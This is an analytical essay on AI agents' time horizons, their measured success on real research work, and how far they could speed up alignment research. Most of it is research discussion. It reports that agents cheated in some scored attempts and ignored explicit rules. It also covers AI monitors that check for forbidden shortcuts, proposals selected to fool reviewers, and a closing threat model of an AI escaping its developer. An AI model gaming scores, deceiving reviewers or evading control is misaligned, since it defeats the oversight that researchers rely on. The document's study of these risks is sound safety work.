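Success rates can differ a lot even between closely related engineering jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for running finished models. If these tasks were equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% would correspond to about four doublings of the time horizon on a curve with METR's average steepness. The tasks probably differed in length, though, which may explain some of the gap.

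An estimate of the safe window should therefore use a separate horizon for each activity that alignment research needs. The table lists four of these activities, ordered from the best-measured horizon to the worst-measured.

| Activity | Level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging and writing code with good tests | Close to METR's horizons if passing the tests is enough, but maintainers would reject about half of the passing work | Doubling about every four months by the tests, possibly slower by the maintainers' standard |
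| Running experiments | Good at monitoring training runs and much weaker at launching them, according to OpenAI; more expensive than people on NanoGPT above a budget of about $3,300 | Newer models do better, but nobody has measured a doubling time |
| Designing an evaluation | No design that METR's staff considered useful; Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" | Up from "clearly below the bar" in a year, with no doubling time |
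| Choosing a research direction | No direct measurement; models do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments | Unknown |

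## Checking the benchmark against real research work

METR tests agents on tasks prepared in advance for that purpose. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates for the jobs their own researchers hand to agents, and these rates imply far shorter horizons than METR's. Much of the difference probably comes from whose working time counts as the length of a task.

### Newcomers' hours and experts' hours

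METR's baseline times include the time a newcomer needs to get to know the task. An expert who works on the same code every day already knows which file to open, why somebody wrote an odd-looking function and which tests are unreliable.

Thomas Kwa and his colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on issues (requests for a repair or a small new feature) from METR's internal code repository and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If a maintainer can resolve an issue in 20 minutes, a contractor would need between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours, and METR's usual method would record the contractor's time.

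The comparison covered only a few issues in one repository, so the range is rough. The table uses this range to convert three of METR's 50% horizons into experts' hours.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | Expert's time, if 5 times faster | Expert's time, if 18 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 2.4 hours | 40 minutes |
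| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 8 hours | 2.2 hours |

If the ratio stays constant, agents would be able to do a given amount of an expert's work 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later, or 9 to 17 months later if horizons double every four months.

The ratio has a larger effect on whether an agent is worth using at all, because the success rate needed is the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work divided by the time the job would take without it. If instructing and checking take 30 minutes, a contractor who would need eight hours for the job benefits from an agent that succeeds about 6% of the time. An expert who would need 48 minutes for the same job needs an agent that succeeds about 63% of the time.

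The ratio may well be smaller for long projects. If a newcomer needs 30 hours to learn how a system works, a job that takes an expert 5 hours takes the newcomer 35, or seven times as long. A project that takes the expert 500 hours takes the newcomer 530, only 6% longer, though nobody has made the comparison on projects that long. If the ratio does shrink this way, METR's horizons would overstate how much agents help experts with short tasks but be fairly accurate about when agents can carry out long projects alone. The safe window would then be shorter, because its lower edge would come later and its upper edge would barely move.

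### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test directly whether AI saves experts time. The 16 participants were experienced developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

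The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even after finishing, they believed it had made them 20% faster.

The contractor comparison makes this less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about one hour, while two hours of a maintainer's work would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. On METR's curve, the model would complete fewer than one in ten tasks of that length by itself. The developers were working alongside the AI, so its chance of finishing alone only partly explains the result, but they often had to read and repair poor work.

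METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

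The true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. METR considered the new data weak evidence and decided to redesign the experiment.

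Models from early 2025 had a horizon of an hour on the benchmark, but experts worked more slowly with them. The second trial suggests that this had changed by the end of that year, but it doesn't show by how much. The first trial also shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey of researchers.

### What OpenAI and Google report

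OpenAI has data on far more tasks than METR's trials covered, but less control over them. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it measures whether agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. An AI classifier judges the outcome of each task, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

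Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The need for intervention matters less for the lower edge of the safe window than for the upper edge. A researcher can easily correct an agent once during a day's work, but an agent acting against its supervisors would have to work without such help.

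In its second report, in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention. On tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These percentages could mislead in at least two ways. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison, so the November figures aren't a simple continuation of the September ones. Researchers may also have learned what agents are good at and given them more of those tasks, which would raise success rates without any improvement in the models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) raises the same possibility.

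The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger. Giving old and new models the same sample of past requests would separate the effect of better models from that of better delegation.

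Excluding uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better. A classifier can easily check whether a program ran but may be unable to determine whether an analysis was sound. If so, the remaining tasks would include too few of the judgment tasks on which agents do worst.

Success also depends on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code (the software that runs finished models). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building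 research infrastructure.

The coding jobs are among those agents do worst on here, although programming is usually considered their strength. These jobs may depend more on knowledge of OpenAI's systems, and the code has to work with everything already there, whereas most benchmark tasks stand alone. Lee makes a similar point about workplaces in general, where tasks are connected, goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

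Researchers at OpenAI nevertheless use agents heavily. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices, enough to pay for two human working days at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports a small survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

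The survey is weak evidence of time saved because METR's developers judged their own speed so badly. OpenAI's usage is also weak evidence because its staff don't pay for it. Falling attendance is better evidence because it shows what people did.

Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. It covers only one period, so it can't show growth. According to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the chart implies an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on tasks inside the company.

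Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The share can't be converted into a time horizon because it doesn't give success rates by task length.

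### From success rates to horizons

OpenAI's percentages allow a rough estimate of its agents' time horizons. The estimate uses METR's logistic curve and assumes that every task in a group has the group's geometric midpoint length, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one. Before rounding, the second midpoint is exactly twice the first.

In March, the odds of success were 0.30 to 1 on the shorter tasks (23% divided by 77%) and 0.15 to 1 on the longer ones, so the odds halved when the task length doubled. At that rate, the length has to halve about 1.7 times from 2.8 hours to make the odds even, which gives a 50% horizon of 0.85 hours, or 51 minutes. Halving it twice more brings the odds to 4 to 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

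In October, the odds were 0.85 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 0.54 to 1 on the longer ones. Starting from the shorter tasks, a third of a halving in task length is enough to reach even odds, at 2.2 hours. But each halving now improves the odds by a factor of only 1.6, so reaching 4 to 1 takes three more halvings, which brings the task length down to 16 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
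|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Steepness β | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The first two rows are OpenAI's estimates. Everything below them is a calculation from those four percentages, and OpenAI didn't publish it.

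The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, but the 80% horizon hardly grew because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. The odds of success improved 3.6-fold on the longer tasks, where agents had failed most often, and 2.8-fold on the shorter ones.

A mix of very different jobs, such as monitoring training runs and writing inference code, also flattens the curve, so a flatter curve doesn't necessarily mean that agents have trouble with easy work. Some requests may also be impossible because the instructions are ambiguous or the agent's tools are broken. These requests lower the success rate at every task length and matter most at an 80% success target, which leaves little room for failures.

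If one request in ten was impossible in both months, the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would have risen from 15 to 26 minutes, and the doubling time would have been nine months instead of 19.

The 80% horizon is also far outside the range of the data, since the shortest tasks in the calculation take two hours, so small errors in the percentages can change it a lot. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes and its doubling time less than five months. At 40%, the 80% horizon would be two minutes, lower than in March. The 50% horizon would change only to 2.4 hours in the first case and 1.8 hours in the second.

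The arithmetic behind the five-month doubling time at 50% is therefore reasonably solid, though the data cover only seven months and a changing set of tasks. The 19-month figure deserves little confidence unless data on shorter tasks support it.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, an agent would complete about 17% of three-day tasks (24 working hours) without help. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern can ask for directions and doesn't have to succeed at most of its tasks. But taking the announcement to mean a three-day horizon would overestimate the agent's 50% horizon by a factor of eleven.

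### Naam's argument that the gap is growing

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks charts like METR's are badly misleading about AI's current abilities and their growth. His calculation has the advantage of using OpenAI's monthly series rather than just two months of it. After raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, he gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, which happens to match the unadjusted estimate from the two groups of longer tasks.

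Naam compares this real horizon with the one predicted from benchmarks. METR had no reliable measurements for the newest models on its older suites, so he estimates their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. By his estimate, the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, is off by a factor of more than 100.

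Part of this gap comes from comparing the working hours of people with different expertise. Naam acknowledges that METR's task lengths reflect how long generally skilled programmers take and that specialists could be up to ten times faster, but he replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. Even so, a factor of ten would reduce them to 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. With METR's full range of 5 to 18, the remaining gap is between 1.8 and 8.2. This correction assumes that OpenAI and Google estimate the time of someone who knows the systems. If they mean a newcomer's time, it doesn't apply and the whole gap needs another explanation.

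Naam's predicted horizons are also extrapolations. A 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours at 80%, but the longest on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. These ratios are probably too low, because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers used in October, but they show that the size of the gap depends heavily on the conversion from the index.

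The benchmark and the real work are easier to reconcile at 50%. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated for October. That ratio is at the top of METR's range for the difference between contractors and maintainers, so context could explain almost all of the gap. The remaining difference at 80% would then come from the flatter curve, which reflects how varied and sometimes badly specified real requests are.

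A gap of constant size would only delay the progress the benchmark predicts. Naam accepts this, since exponential growth makes up even a hundredfold difference in about seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would have predicted.

How fast the gap between METR's horizons and the real ones grows depends on the success rate. If METR's horizons double every four months and the real 80% horizon doubles every 19, the gap at 80% doubles every five months. If the real 50% horizon doubles every five months, the gap at 50% takes 20 months to double, and both doubling times are uncertain enough that it may not be growing at all.

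Past measurements can't settle it either. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 14 times the 51 minutes calculated for March, a gap not much smaller than October's 18-fold one. But OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.2 had about half of Opus 4.6's horizon. If GPT-5.2 is used for the comparison, the March gap is sevenfold and would have more than doubled by October.

Naam has shown that a week-long benchmark horizon is not a reason to plan on agents doing week-long research tasks reliably. His evidence for slow growth is weaker because it covers only a few months of the 80% horizon, but it still matters for the lower edge of the window. If assistants have to complete one-hour tasks without help 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 19 months, they will reach that level in about three years. If it doubles every five months, they will reach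 it in nine months. Agents whose work people check can be useful much earlier.

### Open-ended research

OpenAI and Google measure success on tasks that a researcher has already chosen and described. Peter Kirgis and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, tested whether agents could take on a whole research question. They reported the results in July 2026, and two team members summarised them in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026).

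The team worked with researchers who had written two unpublished papers on AI. The researchers wrote down the main question of each paper, and an agent then had six days, thousands of dollars for model use, and computing power to produce a paper answering it. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the original study. The results weren't public, so the agents couldn't have found them online or seen them in training. The researchers, who had spent months on the questions, reviewed the agents' papers.

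The reviewers rejected both. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had handled all the engineering. They had also proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar results.

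The team spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. The agents had used AI tools to review their own drafts, and the reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to what they already had instead of designing a better experiment. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent and hours left before the deadline, although they could see how much remained and had instructions to use it. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be.

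A longer horizon on well-specified tasks wouldn't necessarily fix these failures, because they have little to do with running out of time or forgetting the goal. Poor use of a budget seems fixable with better training or better software around the model. It is probably harder to get a model to tell whether a negative result means the idea is bad or the data are bad.

Two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the logs show that the agents' own reviews identified many of the same faults. The test didn't measure success rates by task length, so it can't be used to calculate a time horizon. It does show that an agent can handle the engineering of a months-long project in six days and still fail at the research.

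OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Infobae reports that those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

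These interviews can't show how much worse the models would have been without Codex's suggestions, and the researchers chose which ideas to mention. The change is small, from no main ideas to a few shared ones in one area over about two months. But one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

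## Judging how much short tasks can add to alignment research

If people keep supplying most of the main ideas, the lower edge of the safe window depends on how much of the other work consists of tasks short enough to give to AI, and on how long people spend checking the results.

### One project in pieces

A typical project might test whether a probe can detect deception. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers train the probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers, then test whether it can tell the two apart in new cases.

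The table splits such a project into tasks. The times are invented but plausible for someone who knows the field, and they total 200 hours, or five working weeks. "Yes" means that one piece of the task is no longer than the assistant's 50% horizon for that kind of work.

| Task | Total time | Length of one piece | 1-hour horizon | 8-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and defining deception | 20 hours | judgment task | no | no | no |
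| Literature search | 15 hours | 1 hour | yes | yes | yes |
| Collecting honest and deceptive answers | 30 hours | 8 hours | no | yes | yes |
| Writing code to record internal states and train probes | 45 hours | 8 hours | no | yes | yes |
| Launching and watching runs | 15 hours | 1 hour | yes | yes | yes |
| Routine analysis | 15 hours | 8 hours | no | yes | yes |
| Repeating the whole test on another model | 40 hours | 40 hours | no | no | yes |
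| Interpreting a surprising result | 20 hours | judgment task | no | no | no |

An assistant with a 1-hour horizon can take on 15% of the hours, one with an 8-hour horizon 60%, and one with a 40-hour horizon 80%.

The other 20% is judgment, and a longer horizon on coding doesn't necessarily help with that. Suppose the probe catches a model that lies about facts but misses one that flatters a user by agreeing with him. Flattery may not be deception in the relevant sense, some examples may be mislabelled, or the probe may have learned to recognise a writing style. Each explanation calls for a different next experiment, and no program can score the choice between them.

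People can also split long jobs. The 40-hour repetition could become five one-day jobs for an assistant with an 8-hour horizon, but somebody has to specify all five and notice if a choice made on Monday spoils Thursday's work. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) expected early powerful systems to do large technical projects this way. Developers would train them on small tasks with quick feedback and combine their work in big collaborations, at first with many people involved.

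### The bottleneck formula

The gain from handing over part of a project follows a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

- s is the share of the work that people hand over.
- k is how many times faster that share gets done.

If the project used to take one unit of time, the part that people keep still takes 1 − s, and the rest shrinks from s to s/k. With s = 0.6 and k = 10, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 units, so it goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if the assistant worked infinitely fast, the speed-up would only be 2.5. Raising s to 0.8 while keeping k at 10 helps much more, increasing the speed-up to 3.6.

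A k of 10 may be too high. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several. If "several" means four, k is 4, and handing over 60% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.8.

The research time that AI agents don't shorten includes waiting as well as human work. A week-long training run still takes a week even if an agent wrote the code in ten minutes, and some questions arise only after earlier ones are answered. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* credits the researcher Nate Soares with the point that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if other parts get faster.

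The formula also leaves out checking and failure, which can be added as follows:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s × (1/k + c + 1 − p))

Here c is the time people spend instructing the assistant, checking its work and joining the pieces, as a fraction of the time the work would have taken them. The success rate p is the share of delegated work that turns out well, and people do the rest themselves.

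The next table applies both formulas to the probe project, with k = 10 and an assumed steepness of 0.6, METR's average. At that steepness, an assistant with an 8-hour horizon completes 86% of the one-hour pieces and half of the 8-hour pieces.

| 50% horizon | Share handed over | Speed-up without checking or failures | Speed-up if checking costs 25% | Speed-up if checking costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
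| 1 hour | 15% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 8 hours | 60% | 2.2 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| 40 hours | 80% | 3.6 | 1.48 | 1.80 |

Most of the apparent gain from the 8-hour assistant disappears, mainly because it fails so many of the longer pieces. Reducing the effort spent on checking also helps a lot. For the 40-hour assistant, cutting it from 25% to 10% helps as much as lengthening the horizon to 160 hours would.

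Combining the pieces can take more work than reading each of them. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that even correct results could add up to an overconfident assessment of a system's safety. They expect AI systems to make more similar mistakes than different people do, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. If ten agents all conclude that a probe works, they may all have missed the same flaw in the examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

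On the other hand, both formulas assume that researchers would do the same project with or without AI. AI labour might let them test a hundred versions of the probe instead of three and find one they would never have reached by hand. The formulas omit this benefit because they measure only the speed-up on the original project.

### Whether weak systems can do the work that matters

Jan Leike, who then worked on OpenAI's alignment team, built a research strategy on this benefit. He used the term in *Alignment MVP* (Leike, 2022), three years before Carlsmith did. People might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, so he proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its successors.

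He argued that such a system needn't be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try many things in parallel. He also found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and asked what the best of 100 or a million ideas from a future model would look like. Alignment research had more good projects than people to pursue them, so automation would let organisations turn computing power into progress.

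Christiano agreed that AI would become useful for alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. He expected systems to help first in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before AI could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could, he thought, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He granted that AI systems might still fail to solve alignment, just as people had.

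Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that weak systems can't provide the help that matters. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that a system that is safe only because it is weak doesn't stop another developer from building a stronger one a few months later. Preventing that would require a "pivotal act", a use of AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs (the chips used to train AI), which he offers as a rough guide to the power required, not as a plan.

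If people could already do such a thing, he argues, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. The system must therefore work out something they can't, and the abilities it uses to do so will carry over to tasks nobody wants it to do. People couldn't make it safe by checking its plans, because an AI whose plans they fully understand is weaker than they are in that field.

The two sides disagree partly about how much help is enough. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with an assistant saving two weeks on a probe study, but it implies that many such savings wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Christiano rejects the search for a single decisive act. He thinks aligned systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

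The bottleneck formula gives Yudkowsky some support. If the decisive fifth of alignment research needs abilities that only dangerous systems have, safe assistants can make the whole effort at most five times as fast, and people still have to do that fifth themselves. But that limit would rule out success only if people couldn't finish their part in the time available, and a fivefold speed-up would help them considerably. Leike and Christiano have the better argument about where to set the lower edge, because it marks where help becomes worthwhile, not where it becomes sufficient.

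They also disagree with Yudkowsky about how hard it is to check results. Christiano says that verifying a result is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the 2022 discussion of Leike's post, one commenter objected that an AI trained to produce proposals people like will also learn to produce proposals that fool them.

Another commenter illustrated this by supposing that 2^200 possible texts would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, but only 2^100 of them would be correct. A promising text picked at random would then almost certainly be wrong, so something besides the reviewer's approval would have to steer the AI towards a correct one. Someone replied that the same argument would also apply to proposals by people, yet those are sometimes right. But people mostly make honest mistakes, as a further comment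 noted, and nobody has selected their proposals for getting past a reviewer.

Leike replied that people probably can't reject every bad proposal unaided, and he put his hopes in reviewers with AI help. He also thought it far worse to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one, since an AI can always produce more. That defence works for ideas that take little work to produce and that a reviewer can discard quickly, but it works less well for an argument that takes 40 hours to produce and 30 hours to check.

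Reviewers may also have to learn how to check the work. One participant in the discussion guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning to recognise good ciphers. Research on deception probes is new, so checking the early projects could take more effort than the table assumes, though that effort could fall later.

### Empirical and conceptual work

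Carlsmith takes a middle position, dividing alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where people have to rely on their own judgment of the arguments. In the probe project, writing the code and running the tests are empirical work, while deciding what counts as deception is largely conceptual.

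He proposes to automate the empirical work first and use the results to make the rest easier to trust. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how well people supervise AI systems, how models behave in situations unlike their training, and how to detect a model that hides its aims. Better answers to those questions would improve the methods for judging conceptual work. In the formula, doing the empirical work first would lower c for the conceptual work and raise the share that people can hand over.

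The plan fails if conceptual progress has to come first, for instance because nobody can design a meaningful experiment on deception without a better account of what deception is. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay also worries that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue but have to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. Leike himself had named a related drawback, which is that empirical alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research day to day, so an assistant good enough for one will be good enough for the other.

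Reports from OpenAI fit Carlsmith's division. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

### Alignment failures with a score

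The best evidence that short tasks can add up to alignment research comes from problems with a numerical score. Agents had already outperformed human researchers on one such problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models:

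- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a given source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then searched for a training method that would reduce the failure in a small open model. An agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored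 it. The search continued until the scores stopped improving, for at most 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the method closed some share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its score was the geometric mean of those shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another would score 16%, while an ordinary average would give 34%. To score well, the agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark, not just the easiest.

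For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

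In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After an average run of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

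The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test an idea, see its score and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of many quick attempts than of the agents' ability. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, so few laboratories could afford to have researchers make that many attempts.

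The agents also did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 that didn't. People still shaped the direction of the research, because they had already chosen the failures, selected the benchmarks and inspected examples from each one by hand. That work corresponds to defining deception in the probe project.

A score suits short-horizon agents because it allows a long search to be split into short attempts. Every attempt began in a fresh session. The leaderboard, the shared code and a memory file carried what the agents had learned from one attempt to the next, so no agent had to keep track of a two-day plan. By METR's rule for what counts as one task, the search was a short task repeated many times.

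The score also removes most of the work of checking, and people don't have to redo the failures because an agent can try something else. Suppose people hand over 80% of a project, the agents finish that part ten times as fast as people would, including all their failed attempts, and supervision takes 5% of the time people would have spent on that part. The speed-up is then 1 / (0.2 + 0.08 + 0.04), or about 3.1, even if most attempts fail.

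But someone has to make sure the scores can be trusted. A later review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that ran the same model again hoping for a luckier result. The test for lost abilities was also loose. Performance on an instruction-following benchmark fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a model has worked for days, since each attempt would take far longer than half an hour.

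Claude Opus 4.8 also produced the two research papers that expert reviewers rejected in July 2026. It succeeded when a program scored each attempt and failed when it had to judge its own progress, a difference that its time horizon can't explain.

### A range for the lower edge

For alignment failures that can be scored reliably, the lower edge of the window is probably a 50% time horizon of an hour or two of expert work. Chen and colleagues' agents were already useful in the summer of 2026. The closest available comparison is OpenAI's agents, whose calculated 50% horizon was 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October.

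Mixed projects like the probe study need longer horizons. If a 1.5-fold speed-up, or eighteen months of research in a year, is enough to matter, the extended formula puts the lower edge at about 16 hours with a 10% checking overhead and about 40 hours with a 25% overhead. The 16-hour figure assumes that people also let the assistant try the 40-hour repetition, because at 10% overhead even a 30% chance of success is worth taking. At 25% overhead, doubling the pace would require an assistant that almost never fails. For projects that consist mainly of conceptual work, nobody can state a lower edge in hours.

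The range is therefore about 2 to 40 hours of expert time. METR's chart uses the time newcomers would take, and on that scale 2 expert hours become 10 to 36 hours and 40 become 200 to 720, though the upper figures are probably too high for such long jobs.

Where a laboratory falls in this range depends on how much of its research can be scored reliably, how easily its staff can check the rest, and how large a speed-up it needs. It can improve the first two without waiting for a better model. For example, a good benchmark for a failure that doesn't yet have one could lower the bottom of the range for that problem from tens of hours to one or two.

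## Judging whether a short horizon makes an assistant safe

An upper edge for the safe window makes sense only if a short horizon keeps an assistant from doing catastrophic harm. Evaluators already use horizons to judge safety. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it considered whether the model could automate AI research, or copy itself and run outside anyone's control. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because the new model's 50% horizon was short, at 2 hours 42 minutes. It also found no relevant changes to the model's design, training or access to tools.

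A general argument that short-horizon assistants are safe needs five premises:

1. An AI acting alone can do catastrophic harm only through a long project.
2. A model that fails at long benchmark tasks also fails at long harmful ones.
3. Agents can't assemble a long harmful project from many short tasks.
4. Training on short tasks doesn't give a model long-range aims.
5. People can check short pieces of work well enough to catch the harmful ones.

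The argument can still hold if one premise is false. If premises 1 to 3 hold, the assistant can't do the harm. If premise 4 holds, it has no long-range reason to try, and if premise 5 holds, people will stop it. But these three protections don't fail independently, because a more capable model is likely to be better both at long projects and at getting past reviewers. If ability, aims and checking each had a 20% chance of failing as a protection, the chance of all three failing together would probably be higher than the 0.8% expected from independent failures.

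### Harm without a long project

An AI that tried to escape its developer and gain power would have to copy itself, pay for computers, avoid discovery and keep all this going for months, so premise 1 is plausible for that kind of catastrophe. In other kinds, people do the work that takes a long time.

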